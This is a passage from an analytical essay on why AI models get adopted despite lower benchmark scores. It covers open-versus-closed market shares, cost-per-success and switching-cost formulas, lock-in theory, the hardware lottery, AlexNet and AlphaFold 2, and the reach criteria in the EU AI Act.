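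Closed models' share in 2025 is less certain than Nagle and Yue's 80 percent suggests. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had OpenRouter's internal records, put open models at about a third of tokens in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues show the open share rising to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent by December, after xAI's closed model Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. The estimates may differ because the studies treated free use or particular models differently, but all three show closed models with a majority for most of the year.

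Falling costs are one possible explanation for the change. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

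If a job cost $100 with the leading model one year, a model of the same ability could do it for $10 to $20 the next year, while the new leader would cost $300 to $1,800. Customers satisfied with last year's quality therefore had a growing reason not to use the highest-scoring models. By November 2025, open models were often the cheapest way to reach low and middling scores on GPQA, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

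Demirer and colleagues report that prices fell even faster, about a thousandfold in two years for models as capable as GPT-4. They measured the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer models often use. Their data also start in 2023, when prices were falling especially fast.

The rise of open models fits Nagle and Yue's argument that customers had been slow to use them, but it doesn't show that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Many of the open models people used in 2026 didn't exist then. Use of closed models also kept growing, so much of the new open-model use was probably additional work rather than work moved from closed models. Closed models have also kept their share of spending better than their share of tokens. In August 2026, they handled only 44 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but still received 86 percent of the spending.

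Aubakirova and colleagues called about 30 percent the equilibrium for open models' share of the market, but this proved wrong within months. They also predicted that customers would become more sensitive to price as models grew more alike. That prediction looks more accurate, although the growth of agents could also explain the shift.

Demirer and colleagues found rapid turnover, which fits what happened in 2026. Their elasticity estimate doesn't conflict with those events, because it measured responses to short-run price changes, and they expected companies to take longer to decide how much to use AI. Their Azure records end in June 2025, so the data can't show whether companies still give nearly all their work to one model.

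The 26-model regression is the only one of these usage studies that covers the market after the change. Cheap models with middling scores now handle much of the work, and the highest-scoring models are usually expensive. Benchmark scores could therefore show no overall relation to token use even if most customers would choose the higher-scoring of two models at the same price.

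## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, a model was widely adopted even though another scored higher on a prominent test. Users gained different things from these models, and the developers didn't always make money from them.

| Model people adopted | Higher scorer at the time | What users gained by choosing otherwise | Adoption | Who gained commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
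| Two algorithms from the 2007 Netflix Prize entry | The 2009 winning blend | Most of the accuracy for far less engineering | In service at Netflix in 2013 | Netflix |
| MiniLM | gte-small and many others | A working default, with no stored texts to encode again | 255.4 million downloads in the 30 days before 9 July 2026 | Companies that use it for free |
| Whisper | Cohere's Transcribe (March 2026) | 99 languages and familiar software | 28 million requests in a week on OpenRouter, late November 2026 | Its users and the companies that host it |
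| ChatGPT | Google's Flan-U-PaLM (2022) | A free chat window | About 100 million monthly users, January 2023 | OpenAI |
| Stable Diffusion | Google's Imagen and Parti (2022) | Weights they could run and retrain at home | Many add-ons, but no reliable total | Companies that built paid services on it |
| Llama and Qwen | Closed models such as GPT-4 (2023) | Small models they could retrain | 476.0 million and 942.1 million downloads by March 2026 | Mainly people who adapted them |
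| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | A much lower price | 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, 23–29 November 2026 | Its customers more than DeepSeek |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Probably better results on real software | Most input text on OpenRouter, January–April 2025 | Anthropic |

OpenAI and Anthropic could charge for their models because they controlled access to them. When developers gave away the weights, other companies could sell access to the models or build products on them without paying the developers. Commercial gains did not always mean profit, though, and Anthropic reported an operating loss for the third quarter of 2026.

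In 2022 Google kept Flan-U-PaLM, Imagen and Parti from the public, so their scores couldn't attract users. But making a model available doesn't guarantee that people will use it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared how many companies hosted each open-weight model with how many requests it received. Popular models usually had many hosts, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had a fair number of hosts and little traffic.

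### The cheaper model or the more reliable one

A simple rule explains many of these choices. Among the models a buyer can get, the best one has the highest net value per request:

$$\text{net value} = pV - c - \frac{s}{n}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is good enough, $V$ is how much more a good answer is worth than a failed one, and $c$ is the price of a request. The one-off cost of switching to the model is $s$, which is zero if the buyer already uses it, and $n$ is the number of requests the buyer expects to make with it.

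Suppose model A succeeds 95 percent of the time at $0.020 a request, and model B succeeds 90 percent of the time at $0.002. If switching costs are the same for both, A is the better choice when:

$$V > \frac{0.020 - 0.002}{0.95 - 0.90} = \$0.36$$

A is therefore worth its price only if a failure costs more than 36 cents. A support email in the wrong folder might cost a company five cents of an employee's time. Including expected failures, each email would then cost 0.7 cents with B and 2.25 cents with A. A mistake in a payment program might cost $5 to fix, so each request would cost 50.2 cents with B and 27 cents with A.

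A company with a million emails to sort and 100,000 changes to make to its software would send 91 percent of its requests to B, the cheaper model, but would spend $2,000 on each model. Similarly, open-weight models handled 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 but accounted for 14 percent of the spending.

Aubakirova and colleagues interpret OpenRouter's 2025 data in much the same way. They say providers of closed models can charge more for work where mistakes are serious, while open models attract customers who need to keep costs down. But they couldn't read the requests, so they had to infer how serious a mistake would have been.

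Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a similar rule by comparing three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per problem but made far fewer mistakes. In the paper's results, they are the more economical choice once a mistake costs more than $0.20, although the abstract gives a threshold of $0.01. Even $0.20 is low, because a mistake that takes five minutes to fix costs that much if the worker earns $2.40 an hour.

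Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating human work should usually buy the most powerful model. Most tokens in 2026 went to cheaper models, for good reasons. The reasoning models in the study took up to ten times as long to answer. When a minute of waiting cost $5, they were generally worth using only if a mistake cost more than $10. The study's problems were also unusually hard, and on easy work a cheap model may succeed almost as often as an expensive one. If the cheaper model, B, succeeded 94.9 percent of the time instead of 90, a failure would have to cost $18 before the more expensive model, A, was worth its price.

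Some mistakes do cost that much. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis at about $333, based on an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a payout. Even without counting the harm to the patient, that is more than 900 times the break-even point in the first example.

### When the buyer can try again

A failure costs little if the buyer can detect it and repeat the request. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the price of an attempt by its chance of success:

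$$\text{cost of a correct answer} = \frac{c}{p}$$

A correct answer then costs 2.1 cents with A and 0.22 cents with B. A programmer whose software automatically tests each change is in roughly this position. But the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model that gets a question wrong may keep getting it wrong.

Erol and colleagues also estimated the average cost of solving a problem when a human expert takes over any that a model can't solve for less. On MATH-500, it was $0.21 with DeepSeek's R1 and $0.90 with OpenAI's o1. On the harder AIME 2024, it was $3.41 with R1 and $2.85 with o1. R1 was much cheaper per token, but on AIME it presumably left more of the work to the expert, which outweighed the savings. Which model was cheaper to use therefore depended on the difficulty of the problems, even within mathematics.

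A buyer could also start with a cheap model and pass a question on to a stronger one only when the cheap model is unsure of its answer. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, using the strong model for everything usually worked better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a combination that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was unusually good at judging its own answers. It is hard to know when to pass a question on, which may be one reason most of Azure's business customers gave nearly all their work to a single model in mid-2025.

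### How switching costs change the choice

Suppose a company must spend $5,000 on testing to switch models and expects to make a million requests. Switching then adds half a cent to the cost of each request. If the company already uses B, it should move to A only if a failure costs more than 46 cents. If it already uses A, it should move to B only if a failure costs less than 26 cents. Between those two figures, it should keep the model it has. Two companies with the same work and the same information can therefore have good reasons to use different models.

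Changing models in the middle of a task adds another cost for an agent. Many services charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored, but a new model has to process the whole history again. At $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million stored tokens, reading a 100,000-token history costs 30 cents after a switch instead of 3 cents. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) concludes that switching is worthwhile only when the gain in price or quality exceeds both the lost discount and the cost of moving.

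The rule explains the Netflix case well, because the winning blend required a lot of engineering for a small gain in accuracy. It also explains why customers chose DeepSeek for routine work. It fits Claude only if Claude did better on programmers' own work than on the Aider benchmark.

New projects have no stored embeddings to replace, so the rule doesn't explain why they choose MiniLM over gte-small. Their developers probably never compared the two.

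### Whether an early lead lasts

An early lead can also reinforce itself. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which technologies improve as more people adopt them. An earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), analyses the simplest version, with two technologies and two equally large groups of buyers.

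One group of buyers prefers technology A and the other prefers B. Buyers arrive in random order, and each buys once and keeps the purchase. Each purchase makes that technology more valuable to later buyers, for example because users find faults and the makers fix them.

Suppose the first group values A at 3 points more than B, and each adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. Once B is more than 30 adopters ahead, its lead outweighs this group's preference, so both groups buy B and every further sale increases the lead. If the second group's preference for B is equally strong, both groups buy A once A is more than 30 adopters ahead.

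Until then, each buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The lead reaches one of the two limits after about 900 purchases on average. Each technology has an even chance of taking the whole market, and nobody can tell in advance which one will.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a value of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B becomes better than A once more than 30 people use it. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and this repeats with each later buyer, so nobody adopts B.

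The result depends on a technology improving as more people adopt it. If it gets worse instead, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, buyers turn to the alternative and the two share the market.

Liebowitz and Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that an early choice can last without doing any harm. The alternatives may be no better, or people may have had no way of knowing that they would turn out better. They count lock-in as a market failure only if someone knew, or could have found out, that a better option was worth the cost of choosing it, and they found no convincing example of such a failure.

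They argue that such cases should be rare because people can make money by preventing them. The owner of a better technology can offer the first buyers a discount and recover the money from later ones. Their main example is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, two years before VHS reached American shops. The picture quality was similar, but VHS tapes could record for longer. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it was doing so by more than two to one in the US.

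Economists who defend Arthur's approach dispute Liebowitz and Margolis's version of this history. Liebowitz and Margolis also set a demanding test, which excludes bad outcomes that would cost more to fix than the fix is worth. Still, the video example shows that a two-year lead doesn't guarantee lasting success, even when people benefit from using the same format as everyone else.

### Lock-in among AI models

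The market for language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Llama lost its early lead to Qwen, and the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 were all less than a year old. Many customers of AI models can choose again whenever a new model comes out, whereas the buyers in Arthur's theory choose only once.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models. It found that old versions of models lost share within individual applications, so their decline wasn't due only to old applications losing users. Large companies that have tested a model with their own systems probably switch more slowly. Users of consumer products may switch faster, because the developer usually changes the default model on the day it releases a new one.

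Customers can also stay with a supplier while its models change. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) argues that businesses seldom replace one AI developer with another and usually add a second. This would explain how OpenAI's share of business spending could nearly halve between 2023 and 2025 even though few companies changed supplier. A supplier can keep nearly all its customers and still lose share if they spend most of their new money elsewhere.

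Arthur's model fits a few cases better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Whisper became more useful as people built add-ons and other software for them, and ChatGPT's early users gave OpenAI feedback for training. But ChatGPT's market share had still fallen below half by June 2026.

MiniLM comes closest to the harmful kind of lock-in, since better models are free and anyone can look up their scores. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe is also weaker here, because the maker of a free model earns nothing directly when people switch to it and so has little reason to pay them to switch. But a project that searches short, simple texts may lose so little by using MiniLM that comparing models isn't worth the developer's time. In that case, even MiniLM wouldn't meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for harmful lock-in.

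### The hardware lottery

A technology also needs machines that can run it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals.

The main example is the deep neural network, which has many layers. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but a deep network needs huge numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time, and ordinary processors work through instructions largely one after another. Graphics processors, developed for video games and films, were good at running many multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team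 did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Hardware limits also affect which finished models people adopt. Stable Diffusion, MiniLM and the small Qwen models probably spread partly because people could run them on home computers. But customers who used DeepSeek or Claude through an online service didn't need to own the machines that ran them, so hardware limits don't explain why they chose those models.

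Hooker's argument is mainly about whole lines of research. Developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers designed chips for methods that already had many users, which made other methods relatively slower. Capsule networks, a proposed improvement on the usual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to language models that generate text by diffusion, because chipmakers now design for the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

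This claim is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware by writing software for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which gives manufacturers a market. The hardware lottery may help explain why so many popular models are transformers, but it can't explain why one transformer is more popular than another that runs on the same chips.

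### AlexNet and AlphaFold 2

The top scorer on a benchmark is sometimes widely adopted. AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. All five of its best guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The Toronto team had trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, which other researchers could also buy. Within a few years, deep neural networks had become the standard method for recognising images.

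AlexNet soon lost its lead to deeper networks. Its method spread much further than the model, as happened with matrix factorization after the Netflix Prize. But Netflix contestants improved an already useful system in small steps, while AlexNet reduced failures by more than 40 percent in one year.

AlphaFold 2, from Google's sister company DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. DeepMind published its code in 2021 and opened a free database of predicted structures, which grew to more than 200 million proteins the following year. Biologists around the world now use these predictions.

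Both models had a large lead on a test that closely resembled useful work. CASP tests models on exactly what many biologists need, and developers can't train on the answers because they are unpublished. The alternative, finding a protein's structure in a laboratory, can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 fits the rule for choosing a model because it greatly increased the chance of success on a valuable task and its predictions were free.

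Switching to AlphaFold 2 was also easy, because a biologist could look up a protein in the database without running the model. By contrast, the public couldn't use Flan-U-PaLM, and its lead of about five points over GPT-3.5 was on multiple-choice questions that few people needed to answer.

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are famous because they spread, so they can't show how often a large lead is enough for a model to spread. They do show that people will quickly abandon established methods when a new one is available and much better for their work.

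### Reach in the EU AI Act

A widely used model can also affect society without being the most capable, and European law takes this into account. The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

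Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider when deciding whether to place a model in this category. As of November 2025, five of them concerned the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data, its training computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its benchmark results and other abilities. The other two concerned its reach. They were the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

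Passing 10,000 doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains why a model's reach matters. A slight political bias in a chatbot's answers may have little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model, even one that isn't among the most capable. The researchers think such risks are probably less severe than those from highly capable models, such as help with making weapons, but are almost certainly causing harm already. They acknowledge that regulating widely used but weaker models would burden more companies and could distract from the most dangerous abilities.

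Regulators would also need a good measure of reach. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts because they leave out closed models and don't show how many people use a model or whether those users live in the EU. Surveys are limited because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

The business-user criterion also has a weakness, because it counts businesses that have access to a model, whether or not they use it. Read literally, it could cover every general-purpose model on a platform with 10,000 business customers in the EU, including ones that hardly anyone uses. Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who send a model more than a set number of requests each month. Since many companies may host the same open-weight model, each large host would report its own users, and the regulator would add up the figures.
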